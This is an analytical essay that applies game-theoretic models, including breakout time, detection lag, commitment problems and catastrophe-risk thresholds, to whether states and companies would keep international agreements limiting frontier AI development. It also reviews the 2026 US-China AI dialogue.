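# How the size and speed of the gains from defection affect compliance with AI agreements

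## What counts as a gain from breaking an AI agreement?

An AI agreement is a commitment between states, or between companies, to limit how they develop or use artificial intelligence. The parties might pause the training of more capable systems, set a limit on capability, or cap the computing power each may use. No authority above states can enforce such an agreement between them, so it lasts only while each party expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Defection means breaking the agreement, openly or in secret, while the others keep it. The temptation to defect depends on how much the violator would gain, how soon, and how quickly the others would notice and respond. No treaty yet limits the capability of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI systems, so claims about how states would behave under one rest on models, analogies with arms control, and estimates.

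### Aschenbrenner's objection

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, argued that the temptation to break an AI agreement would be too strong. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, released the manuscript on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter 2024). His argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts. He expected it to come from an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply.

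The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. A government that believes in AI's power strongly enough to worry about its dangers will also see that advantage, and will see that a rival a few months ahead might stay ahead for good. Each side then has reason to dash for superintelligence and to fear that the other will dash first. The chapter says arms control in those conditions "seems extremely unstable" because "'breakout' is too easy". Breakout here means defecting to reach a decisive position before anyone can respond.

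Aschenbrenner's claim applies if the race is tight, and "at least in the early phase around superintelligence". He also wanted an international regime, in which the United States and its allies would build up a clear lead and then offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for giving up their own superintelligence projects. He modelled the offer on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. So he is arguing against a bargain between near-equals, each of which could plausibly win the race.

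Some of his support is weak. He pointed to the poor record of climate treaties and called climate a far easier problem, but excess emissions don't give any country a decisive lead, so that record is relevant to free-riding but hardly at all to breakout. His forecasts are also open to dispute. Kannegieter objected that the manuscript's argument for imminent human-level AI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. The objection to treaties can hold even if his dates are wrong, but it requires the other parties to be too slow to detect and stop a breakout. Otherwise, even a huge and rapid gain wouldn't make breakout attractive.

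### What a breach would yield

The gain depends partly on what the agreement limits. A state or company that breaks a pause gets newer models than anyone else has, and one that breaks a capability ceiling gets a system above the permitted level. Breaking a cap on compute (the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI) lets the violator train larger systems, or train them sooner. If the agreement limits use, the violator may already own the system. For example, if two states promise to keep humans in control of certain weapons, either could break the promise by changing how it operates equipment it has already built, and could gain from this almost immediately.

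An agreement might also cover information about AI systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how parties could verify each other's compliance with agreements that pursue any of three policy goals. One goal is to confirm that the results of model evaluations are authentic. Falsifying those results would not itself give a party any capability, but it could hide capability gained elsewhere.

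### One timeline, four quantities

Four quantities affect how tempting or dangerous a breach is, and people often don't say which one they mean. The size of the gain is how much the violator ends up with. Breakout time runs from the start of a breakout until its gain can no longer be undone. Detection time runs from the start of the breach until another party has convincing evidence of it. Response delay runs from detection until countermeasures take effect.

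The months below are invented, to show how the three durations fit together.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The violator begins its breakout |
| 6 | Another party obtains convincing evidence (detection time: 6 months) |
| 9 | Countermeasures take effect (response delay: 3 months) |
| 12 | The gain becomes irreversible (breakout time: 12 months) |

Here the answer comes with three months to spare. What matters is whether detection time plus response delay is less than breakout time. Put another way, detection must fall within the response window, which is breakout time minus response delay:

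response window = 12 − 3 = 9 months

If the evidence had arrived in month 10, countermeasures would have taken effect in month 13, a month too late. If faster AI progress cut breakout time by two-thirds, to four months, while the response still took three, the time available for detection would shrink by almost nine-tenths, from nine months to one. With a breakout time of two months, even instant detection would not help.

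This calculation does not include the size of the gain. A breach with an enormous potential gain could still fail because it takes years, while nobody could prevent another that offers only a modest gain. Aschenbrenner's objection combines a very large gain with a very short breakout time, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Temporary and permanent gains

Breakout time only makes sense for gains that become permanent, and many would be temporary. A company that secretly trained a better model might win customers until its rivals caught up, and a state might have better intelligence analysis or stronger cyber operations for a period. These gains accumulate for as long as the lead lasts. If a violator gains 2 units of benefit per month, it gains 18 units if others end the breach after nine months and 8 if they end it after four. Every month saved in detection or response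 therefore reduces the violator's gain, and there is no single deadline after which detection is too late to matter.

When the gain from a violation is permanent, other parties have to stop the violator before it secures that gain. The clearest case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. If reaching that lead takes twelve months, other parties could still prevent it in month 11, but by month 13 the violator could defeat their attempt. Slightly late detection is useless against a permanent gain, though it works almost as well as prompt detection against a temporary one. Estimates of how large and lasting an AI lead would be are therefore central to whether Aschenbrenner is right.

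### An open dash and a covert project

A violator can race openly, either after announcing its withdrawal or by no longer pretending to comply. In such an open dash, the other parties detect the violation almost immediately, and the outcome depends on whether they can respond before breakout is complete. A violator can instead run a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the other parties in breach of the agreement. It accepts the burden of concealment, and probably slower work, in the hope that the response window will run out before anyone has convincing evidence.

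The design of the agreement affects which route looks better. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares two ways of using mechanisms built into AI chips. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves enforce the limits. Under a verification-based agreement, the chips help each party check what the others are doing, but any party can still stop complying at any moment.

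The second arrangement looks more fragile because any party could suddenly defect, but the others could abandon the limits just as suddenly. If verification works in close to real time, the violator would have very little time, perhaps only hours, to complete its decisive action. Enforced limits make breaches harder, but they can also delay the response. A state could spend years secretly learning to disable the restrictions on its chips. When the others discovered this, they would still have to work out how to unlock their own, and the violator would extend its lead in the meantime.

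*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that the verification-based form would likely be more stable, provided the agreement can address the risks that motivated it for as long as the verification holds. The argument concerns a proposed design with no record of use. It also assumes that resuming the race is an adequate response to a violation, which would keep the violator from racing unopposed but wouldn't cancel its head start.

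### The four payoffs

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes this decision using four payoffs. Each of two parties either complies with the agreement or breaks it. If both comply, each gets C. If only one breaks it, that party gets T and the other gets S. If both break it and race, each gets R.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models the verification of AI restraint as computing power grows, provides numbers for the table. Its worked example sets C at 2.5, and its other figures imply that R is 1 and T is 3.2. Setting S at 0 completes the table. The first entry in each cell is party A's.

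| | B complies | B breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | C, C (2.5, 2.5) | S, T (0, 3.2) |
| A breaks the agreement | T, S (3.2, 0) | R, R (1, 1) |

If B complies, A gets 3.2 by breaking the agreement and 2.5 by complying. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking and 0 by complying. A does better by breaking in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both break and each gets 1. Each would have got 2.5 if both had complied. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which T > C > R > S.

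If T falls to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, A prefers to comply when B complies, since 2.5 is more than 2. A still prefers to break when B breaks. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after the story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual compliance is now stable, meaning that neither party gains by departing from it alone. Mutual racing is also stable. Which one the parties reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

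The table separates two motives that Aschenbrenner combined in one sentence, the incentive to race ahead and the fear that others will act on it. The incentive is the gap between T and C. The fear comes from the gap between R and S, which is the loss from being the only one who kept the promise. Moving from the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt removes the incentive but leaves the fear unchanged. A smaller gain from defection therefore makes compliance possible but does not guarantee it. Besides deterring violators, verification reassures parties who would comply if they could be sure that the others would too.

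T is the payoff from a breach that the other parties don't respond to, but a party deciding whether to defect can't be sure they won't respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a violator gets R, the payoff from the race that would have happened without an agreement, if the others catch it in time, and T if they don't. With T at 3.2, R at 1 and a 50% chance of being caught, a breach is worth 0.5 × 3.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.1 on average, which is less than the 2.5 from compliance. A game that is a prisoner's dilemma when judged by T alone can therefore become a stag hunt if detection is likely enough, even though T hasn't changed.

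The payoffs, including T, are each party's own valuations. One reason for violation, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is that the benefits of more capable AI go mainly to its developers while the catastrophic risks fall on all of humanity. A violator that considers only its own interests therefore counts nearly all of the benefit in T but only its own share of the risk.

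The same payoff table applies to companies. Aschenbrenner observed that AI developers might want to "spend" part of their lead on solving safety problems. Western companies would have to coordinate to do this, he argued, because competition could push all of them to race. A developer that slows down alone risks S. Slowing down is less risky when it has a comfortable lead or its competitors slow down too, so a company's promise to pause may hold only in those cases.

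### What exists in late 2026

The commitments between the two leading AI powers are far weaker than anything in the table. China and the United States held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during their regular trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman's briefing in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that both governments would first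 need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

The two governments had scheduled the next exchange for November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters the next day that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree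 on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither KJZZ nor VOA mentions a separate November session of the dialogue.

None of this limits frontier capability. A government that withheld a notification from the incident channel would gain secrecy but no new capability. The military understanding at least limits use, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained publicly how anyone would monitor compliance. There is therefore no basis for estimating how long a breach would go unnoticed. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

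At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), which cites CBS News. A remark to reporters is poor evidence of how large the gain would really be, but it is better evidence of what one party to any future agreement believes about T. Right or wrong, that belief would affect the party's decision to comply.

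## How do the size and speed of the gain change the choice to comply?

The payoff table describes a choice made only once. An AI agreement would run for years, so a government tempted to break it would have to weigh what it gains before the others respond against what it loses afterwards. The threat that the others will race later can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, because it gives each party a reason to comply now.

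In *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that rivals cooperate more easily when the shared stake is large and the players are few. *Agreements Have a Clock* says that a pause between the two leading AI powers would meet both conditions. A large shared stake means a wide gap between C and R. With few players, it is easier to tell who broke the agreement, and nobody can leave the punishing to someone else. Their school, cooperation theory, also stressed the "shadow of the future", which is how much states care about later payoffs and how likely they are to keep dealing with each other. We can't tell from this work how large a temptation an agreement can survive.

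### How long a violator can go unanswered

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived an exact limit from a model in which two states each receive C per year while both comply. If one breaks the agreement, it receives T per year for a period L, during which the other state hasn't noticed or can't yet respond. After that, both race forever, and each receives R per year. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. Fearon used it for convenience and noted that his main results don't depend on it.

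He called L the detection lag, but it covers both detection time and response delay.

States care less about payoffs that are further away, and the discount rate ρ measures how much less. At 10% a year, a payoff due in one year counts for about 90% of the same payoff today, and an income of 1 per year forever is worth 1/ρ, or 10. Compliance is therefore worth

C/ρ

A breach yields T up to time L and R from then on, which is worth

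[T(1 − e^(−ρL)) + R e^(−ρL)] / ρ

Compliance pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by ρ and collecting terms gives

C ≥ T − (T − R) e^(−ρL)

e^(−ρL) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

Taking logarithms turns this into a limit on the lag:

L ≤ ln((T − R)/(T − C)) / ρ

The table sets C at 3 and R at 1. These values are invented, and the figures for T are not estimates of what a state could gain from AI.

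| T | Extra gain per year (T − C) | Longest tolerable lag, ρ = 10% | Longest tolerable lag, ρ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 6.9 years | 3.5 years |
| 20 | 17 | 1.1 years | 6.7 months |
| 50 | 47 | 5 months | 2.5 months |

A larger gain requires faster detection because the penalty doesn't grow with the gain. Racing reduces the violator's payoff by C − R, or 2 per year, whatever it gained beforehand. Even if that loss began immediately and lasted forever, its present value would be only 20. If T is 5, a violator gains an extra 2 per year and must go undetected for almost seven years to benefit from the breach. If T is 50, it gains an extra 47 per year, so after five months it has gained about 19, enough to offset its losses from all the later racing. Once T is large, doubling the extra gain roughly halves the longest detection lag that still deters a breach.

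A T of 50 leaves two months to find the breach if countermeasures take three months. If countermeasures take six months, no monitoring system could find the breach early enough.

How the agreement divides its benefits also affects compliance. Suppose it yields 6 units per year and one party gets 4 while the other gets 2. With T at 5 and R at 1, the favoured party would comply even with a lag of nearly 14 years, but the other would comply only if the lag were no more than 2.9 years. Because the agreement needs both to comply, the uneven split cuts the tolerable lag from 6.9 years to 2.9. Fearon added that a state which suffers more when cooperation fails will accept a worse deal.

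The formula does not include S because each party compares breaching with complying on the assumption that the other complies. Meeting the limit therefore removes the incentive to break the agreement, but each party may still fear that the other will break it, as in the stag hunt.

### When punishment comes too late

The formula assumes that a response ends the violator's gain. This is reasonable in a trade dispute, where the injured country can raise its own tariffs. But if a violator completes a breakout and the others can no longer force it back to R, it receives T forever without later punishment. T/ρ then exceeds C/ρ at every discount rate, as long as T is greater than C.

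An agreement therefore has to meet the shorter of two limits, the tolerable lag and the breakout time. With T at 5, the formula allows a lag of almost seven years, but a breakout time of twelve months would reduce the limit to twelve months. The tolerable lag depends on the size of the gain and the breakout time on its speed, so a modest gain can defeat an agreement if it becomes permanent quickly enough.

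Fearon recognised this exception. He wrote that when current dealings change the future balance of power, retaliation may no longer be effective by the time a state wants to use it. He gave the example of civil wars, in which a faction that takes control of the state can eliminate or permanently weaken its opponents with a single betrayal.

A permanent gain also changes the effect of patience. Suppose a covert project yields nothing for two years while the state pays for it and hides it, and then yields 5 per year forever. Compliance yields 3 per year throughout. At a discount rate of 10%, the project is worth about 41 and compliance 30, so the state defects. At 30%, the project is worth about 9.9 and compliance 10, so the state complies. In the ordinary repeated game, patient states are more likely to comply, but here they are more likely to defect because they give more weight to the gains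 that follow the first two years.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) argue in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that war can be a rational choice even when neither side has misjudged the other. States usually have a short-run incentive to settle, because fighting is costly. But if doing better than an opponent today also means doing better tomorrow, the rewards of winning compound, and a state that settles gives up the chance of a permanent advantage.

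McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested a related theory in a laboratory, where the parties could not write complete contracts with each other. As predicted, open conflict became more likely as the future became more important. The experiment is decent evidence that people respond to this incentive when the rules create it, but it doesn't show whether governments in an AI race would face it.

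### When power shifts faster than promises can follow

The party with the most to fear from a breakout is also a danger, because it may act first. Powell (2006) explains why in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Because war is destructive, some peaceful division would nearly always leave both sides better off than fighting. States sometimes fail to agree on one because they can't commit to honouring it later, and this failure is most likely when a large, rapid shift in power is coming.

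His model has two sides dividing a stream of benefits. Either can use force to lock in an expected share, at the cost of destroying part of the stream. Let M₁ be what the rising side can secure by force, M₂ what its opponent can secure, B the value of the whole stream, and δ the weight that each side gives to next year's payoffs relative to this year's. Bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(next year) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

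The left side is the shift in power. The right side is the surplus, which is what remains after each party gets as much as it could take by force. A large surplus leaves plenty to compensate the party that is losing power. When the shift is larger than the surplus, no credible offer is large enough to compensate that party.

In a simple example, two states share an income of 100 per year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it, and the winner would take the remaining 80 per year. Each state has a 50% chance of winning this year, but next year the rising state's chance will jump to 90%. Each year's income is worth 90% as much as the previous year's, so 1 unit per year from now on is worth 10 in total.

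If the two states fight now, each can expect half of 80 per year, which is worth 400 today. The undamaged stream is worth 1,000, so avoiding war leaves a surplus of 200 over their combined war payoffs. If the rising state waits a year to fight, it could expect 90% of 80 per year, which would be worth 720 then and 648 today. Its power therefore grows by 648 − 400 = 248, which is more than the surplus.

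The most the rising state can offer the threatened state this year is the entire 100. From next year, though, the rising state would accept no less than the 72 per year it could expect from fighting, leaving the threatened state 28 a year. The offer is therefore worth 352 to the threatened state, 100 now plus 252 for later years. Attacking immediately is worth 400, so it attacks. Both states would have preferred an even split forever, worth 500 each, but the rising state would have no reason to keep to that split once it was stronger.

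If the same change took four years, at ten percentage points a year, the largest yearly shift would be 32, far below the surplus of 200, so the two sides could reach a peaceful bargain at every step. The final balance of power is the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from speed alone.

For states that care enough about the future, Powell's condition becomes simpler. War follows if the increase in the rising side's chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the benefits that survives a war, exceeds the fraction destroyed. Here 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.2. When war destroys a fifth of the benefits, any sudden increase of more than 25 percentage points would lead to war.

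*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at Glance, describes a problem that arises when one state is rising and another is declining. The rising state may want to offer a guarantee and the declining one may want to accept it, but both know it would be worthless once the rising state dominates. Aschenbrenner's proposed regime has the same problem. Countries that gave up their superintelligence projects for a promised share of the benefits would lose their ability to compete, and the coalition that made the promise could later ignore them. If they doubted the promise, their best time to race, or to interfere with the leader's project, would be before the lead became clear.

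#### The advantage of moving first

Power can also shift to whichever state attacks first, even if neither has grown stronger. Suppose two states have 100 to share in peace, but only 80 would be left after a war. Each has a 65% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 35% chance if the other does. Attacking first is then worth 0.65 × 80 = 52 to each state. No peaceful division can give both at least 52, because that would take 104. If attacking first raised the chance of winning only to 60%, each would need 48, and a division acceptable to both would exist.

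Powell treated the advantage of a first strike as a power shift because a state that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to attack first. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) restated his point, an actor must either take the advantage or let it pass to the other side. According to Aschenbrenner, both parties in a tight race would fear letting the advantage pass to the other. A government with no ambition to dominate, which would prefer mutual compliance, could still break out because waiting had become too dangerous.

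A concession can also shift power if the thing conceded is itself a source of strength. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. Fearon had earlier shown that small concessions needn't lead to war if each changes the balance of power only slightly, but that they can if one of them crosses a threshold. Chips and data centres might be concessions of this kind in AI negotiations, since a state that agreed to reduce its compute would be less able to resist the next demand.

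#### What better information can't fix

Both states in Powell's model know each other's strength and intentions, and they still fight. He contrasted this with the view that wars come from uncertainty. Britain was unsure in 1938 how far Hitler's ambitions went, and war became more likely as it grew fairly confident that his demands went beyond what it was willing to accept. Similarly, verification can show each party to an AI agreement that the other is complying today, but it can't make a promise about next year credible if the balance of power will be very different by then.

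Powell also described a cost that builds up during peace. A state that could deter its rival indefinitely may still attack, because deterring it forever costs more than trying once to remove the threat. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, when he wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that the endless expense of readiness "would either drive us to war" or towards dictatorship. An AI agreement would create a similar but smaller expense if it obliged each party to maintain both an inspection system and a reserve of compute for a sudden race.

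*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid shifts in economic power as exceedingly rare. Ordinary growth, even when fast, is more like the four-year version of the example than the one-year version. Applying Powell's result to AI therefore assumes that AI could shift power much faster than industrialisation or trade has.

### Why a long future can delay agreement

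Fearon's better-known result concerns the negotiation that comes before compliance. States must choose among many possible agreements, and they disagree about which is best. He modelled this as a war of attrition, in which both sides hold out for their preferred terms, and suffer from having no agreement, until one gives in.

A lower discount rate makes an agreement easier to enforce because states give more weight to later punishment. But it also leads both sides to hold out for better terms, because the winner of the negotiation will enjoy those terms for longer and both sides lose less by waiting. In one example, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, measured against having no agreement, and the states discount the future at 10% a year. The average delay in the slowest equilibrium is then one year. At a discount rate of 5%, it would be two years.

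The tolerable lag in monitoring and the average delay before signing are both inversely proportional to the discount rate. A state that is twice as patient, with half the discount rate, can therefore tolerate monitoring that is half as fast, and in this model it takes twice as long on average to sign.

AI negotiators might disagree about where to set a ceiling on capabilities. The leader would keep its advantage if the pause began at today's capabilities, but not if it began after the follower caught up. This difference matters more the longer the parties expect the pause to last. Governments that expected the agreement to last would therefore have more reason to stall over its terms than governments that expected it to collapse within a year.

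Fearon found some support for his theory in the early Cold War. In a June 1955 memo, Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. This reasoning suggests that he expected the Soviets to give in first. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who had studied the arms negotiations of that period, concluded that most American officials preferred an unrestrained arms race to any agreement they could conceivably get. Fearon replied that Eisenhower and Dulles did regard the race as costly and were holding out for a better outcome in the wider conflict. The memo fits Fearon's reading, but one official's memo can't establish what the government as a whole wanted.

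One weakness of the theory is that it assumes only two deals are available. Negotiators can usually agree on a deal in between, and Fearon acknowledged that bargaining theory makes no clear prediction about delay when they can. He also had no good way to measure discount rates across countries, so he offered his historical cases as a preliminary assessment.

He also argues that if states expect that nobody could enforce an agreement, they have no reason to negotiate seriously. They may instead discuss how monitoring could work, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. The agreements that do exist will then come mostly from areas where enforcement looked manageable, so their good compliance record is weak evidence about harder cases. The 2026 dialogue between the United States and China, with its undefined incident channel, fits this argument, but we would also expect such a dialogue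 if both governments saw little to gain from limits.

### What the results take for granted

All of these models have two players, each a single decision-maker. A third country could free-ride on the punishment of a violator, or overtake both parties while they complied. But more parties can help during negotiations because, as Fearon noted, a state that holds out for better terms risks the others signing without it.

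Leaders' interests can also differ from their country's. Powell considered a country with two domestic factions, where the faction in office is more likely to keep power if it fights and wins than if it settles. That faction may choose war even though the country as a whole would gain from peace. Leaders who expected an AI breakthrough to keep them in power could likewise break an agreement that benefited their country.

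The lag formula also assumes that every breach is detected after exactly L and that no innocent party is ever accused. *Agreements Have a Clock* replaces the fixed lag with a chance of detection during the response window. Under a grim trigger, a single false accusation starts a permanent race. If false accusations occur at a rate of 5% a year, that rate is added to the discount rate, because a party has less to lose by defecting from an agreement that may end by accident. A state with ρ at 10% then behaves as though ρ were 15%. With T at 50, the tolerable lag falls from 5 months to 3.3. Making inspectors quicker to raise the alarm could therefore be self-defeating if they also became wrong more often.

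The assumption that payoffs stay constant may be the hardest to defend for AI. With C at 3, R at 1 and ρ at 10%, a monitoring system that takes three years to produce a response is adequate as long as T stays below about 8.7. If AI progress raises T above that, the agreement is no longer worth keeping, even though its terms and inspectors have not changed. A risk of catastrophe from racing would also change the payoffs, by lowering R and perhaps T.

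The parties may also see the change coming. Suppose T is 5, the lag is three years, and everyone knows when the agreement will end. A violator then loses only the years of cooperation between the response and that date. By the same calculation, a party does better by complying only while at least 7.3 years remain. With less time left the parties would race, and since each can foresee this, the agreement would in effect end 7.3 years early. The same reasoning then applies to the earlier date, and so on until nothing remains of the agreement. Fearon cautioned against putting much weight on this kind of unravelling, because small changes to the model remove it, such as leaving the parties unsure of the final date, but a pause with a published expiry date would remove that uncertainty.

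## Can shared danger make a large gain not worth taking?

Fearon and Powell assume in their models that someone comes out of the contest better off, but a race to build superintelligence might have no winner. Developers could lose control of a system, the rivals could go to war, or someone could use AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Any of these would harm the violator along with everyone else. This shared danger lowers T as well as R. If T falls below C, a party that trusts the other to comply has no reason to break the agreement.

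### Racers who choose their own risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of this problem, on which later work builds. Several teams compete to develop the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the enmity between teams, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

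If n teams compete and none knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams and μ is the highest capability a team can have. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the safety level is 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. Halving the enmity removes the risk. With five teams at full enmity, 80% of races end in disaster.

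The teams in this model know about the danger and accept it because they gain so much by beating a rival they fear. Knowing more about the competition can make them more reckless. In the two-team example, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns either its own capabilities or both teams'. The model contains no agreement, so this result doesn't count against verification in general. But it suggests that inspectors should check compliance without revealing how close the parties are in capability, in case the agreement later collapses.

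### How much danger offsets a given gain

Onni Aarne and James Petrie modelled the decision to break an existing agreement in an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They give compliance a value of 1, and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. Once one party discovers the other's breach, it abandons the agreement too and both race. (The danger of racing might make it hesitate, but the model ignores this.)

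Let W be the value of winning the race, d the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first party to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is unattractive if

W × (1 − d) × q < 1

W reflects the size of the gain, and q reflects its speed. q stays close to 50% if the other party detects the breach quickly, but it is much higher if the violator can build a long lead before being detected.

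In their main example, Aarne and Petrie assume that W is at most 1.5 and d is at least 10%. A breach is then worthwhile only if q exceeds 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. The violator would need odds of roughly three to one, and Aarne and Petrie think good verification could make such odds very unlikely. The table gives the threshold for other values.

| Value of winning (W) | 10% risk of catastrophe | 30% risk | 60% risk |
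|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | Never pays |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | Never pays |
| 5 | 22% | 29% | 50% |
| 10 | 11% | 14% | 25% |

With W at 2 and a 10% risk, a breach is worthwhile for a side whose chance of winning is above 56%, so even a small head start would be enough. With W at 5 and the same risk, an even race is worth 0.5 × 5 × 0.9 = 2.25 to each side, more than twice the value of compliance, so neither would want the agreement.

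The conclusion that agreements could be stable therefore depends heavily on W, which no one has measured. Aarne and Petrie reason that W would be between 2 and 10 for a state that values territory and resources in proportion to their quantity, and near 1 for a state content with what it already has. They chose 1.5 as a compromise.

Their 10% risk is somewhat better supported. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raised the figure because that estimate allowed for the possibility of international coordination and probably left out wars caused by competition over AI. But the researchers' opinions matter here only if governments share them. Using 5% instead of 10% also makes little difference, since the threshold in the main example is still 70%.

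#### A correction to the threshold

At some level of danger, a breach stops paying even for a violator that is certain to win any race that doesn't end in catastrophe. The appendix gives this level as 1/W, but that is a mistake. Setting q to 1 in the condition above gives W × (1 − d) < 1, so the correct level is

d > 1 − 1/W

The two formulas agree only when W is 2. At W = 1.5, the correct level is 33%, but the published formula gives 67%. At W = 5, the correct level is 80%, but the published formula gives 20%. The mistake doesn't affect the 74% result, but for large gains it greatly overstates how well danger deters a breach. When winning is worth 100 times as much as complying (W = 100), it would take a 99% chance of catastrophe to rule out a breach at every q.

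#### A violator that slows down

Even the corrected formula treats the danger as fixed. Aarne and Petrie point out that a violator with a large lead could give up some of it to make its project safer, until defection became attractive again. Danger therefore deters a violator more in a close race, where it has no time to spare for safety, than when it is far ahead.

The leader's advantage also affects whether it would sign. If it has an 80% chance of winning without an agreement, W is 1.5 and the risk is 10%, racing is worth 1.08 to it and an equal agreement only 1. If the risk were 17%, it would prefer the agreement. Alternatively, the weaker party could offer concessions that raise the agreement's value to the leader above 1.08.

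### Is losing as bad as catastrophe?

Aarne and Petrie give defeat and catastrophe the same value, as Armstrong's model does at full enmity. They doubt this assumption themselves, since states would probably prefer being conquered by humans to being destroyed by AI.

The 74% threshold can change if defeat and catastrophe are not both worth 0. If defeat is worth 0.5, half as much as compliance, a violator loses less if its breach fails, and the threshold falls to 61%. If defeat stays at 0 but catastrophe is worth −2, the threshold rises to 89%. If catastrophe is worth −3.5, a 10% risk of it cancels the whole gain even for a violator that is otherwise certain to win.

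So a moderate risk can outweigh a very large gain if the catastrophe is bad enough. With W at 10, a 10% risk of catastrophe would deter a would-be violator otherwise certain to win only if it valued catastrophe at −80 or worse. A government might value catastrophe that low if it cares about its people's survival under any ruler, but one that cares only about staying in power might see little difference between being conquered and extinction.

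Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the cost of catastrophe the central variable and allow it to exceed the value of winning. In their model, two states, one of them possibly ahead, each choose whether to pause or to race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. There are four possible situations:

- When catastrophe is costly enough, both states pause.
- When it is less costly and the states are nearly level, both race.
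- In between, they can face a stag hunt.
- If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

Both states are more willing to pause if the winner's advantage is smaller, or if they are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but argue that it is growing because people increasingly see AI as dangerous. They rely mostly on expert statements and opinion polls, which show only indirectly how a government would weigh catastrophe against defeat. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

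Shared danger is also a weaker deterrent when it comes long after the gain from defecting. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which the risk of domination by a rival is immediate and the risk from misaligned AI comes later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a catastrophe ten years away counts for less than 40% of one today. The paper's finding that the race is a prisoner's dilemma is less informative, because its model defines the payoff as a state's own capability minus a multiple of its rival's and leaves out catastrophe.

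### How much trust a state needs

Once T is below C, the remaining problem is trust. Suppose a state believes that the other will comply with probability p. Complying gives it pC + (1 − p)S on average, and breaking the agreement gives it pT + (1 − p)R. It does better by complying if

p ≥ (R − S) / [(C − T) + (R − S)]

Suppose a state's payoff is 3 if both states comply (C), 2.5 if it alone defects (T), 1 if both race (R) and 0 if it alone complies (S). It then does better by complying only if it is at least 67% confident that the other will comply. If complying alone is much worse, with S at −5, it must be 92% confident. Neither state wants to break an agreement that the other keeps, but in this second case both will race if each sees an 8% chance that the other will defect.

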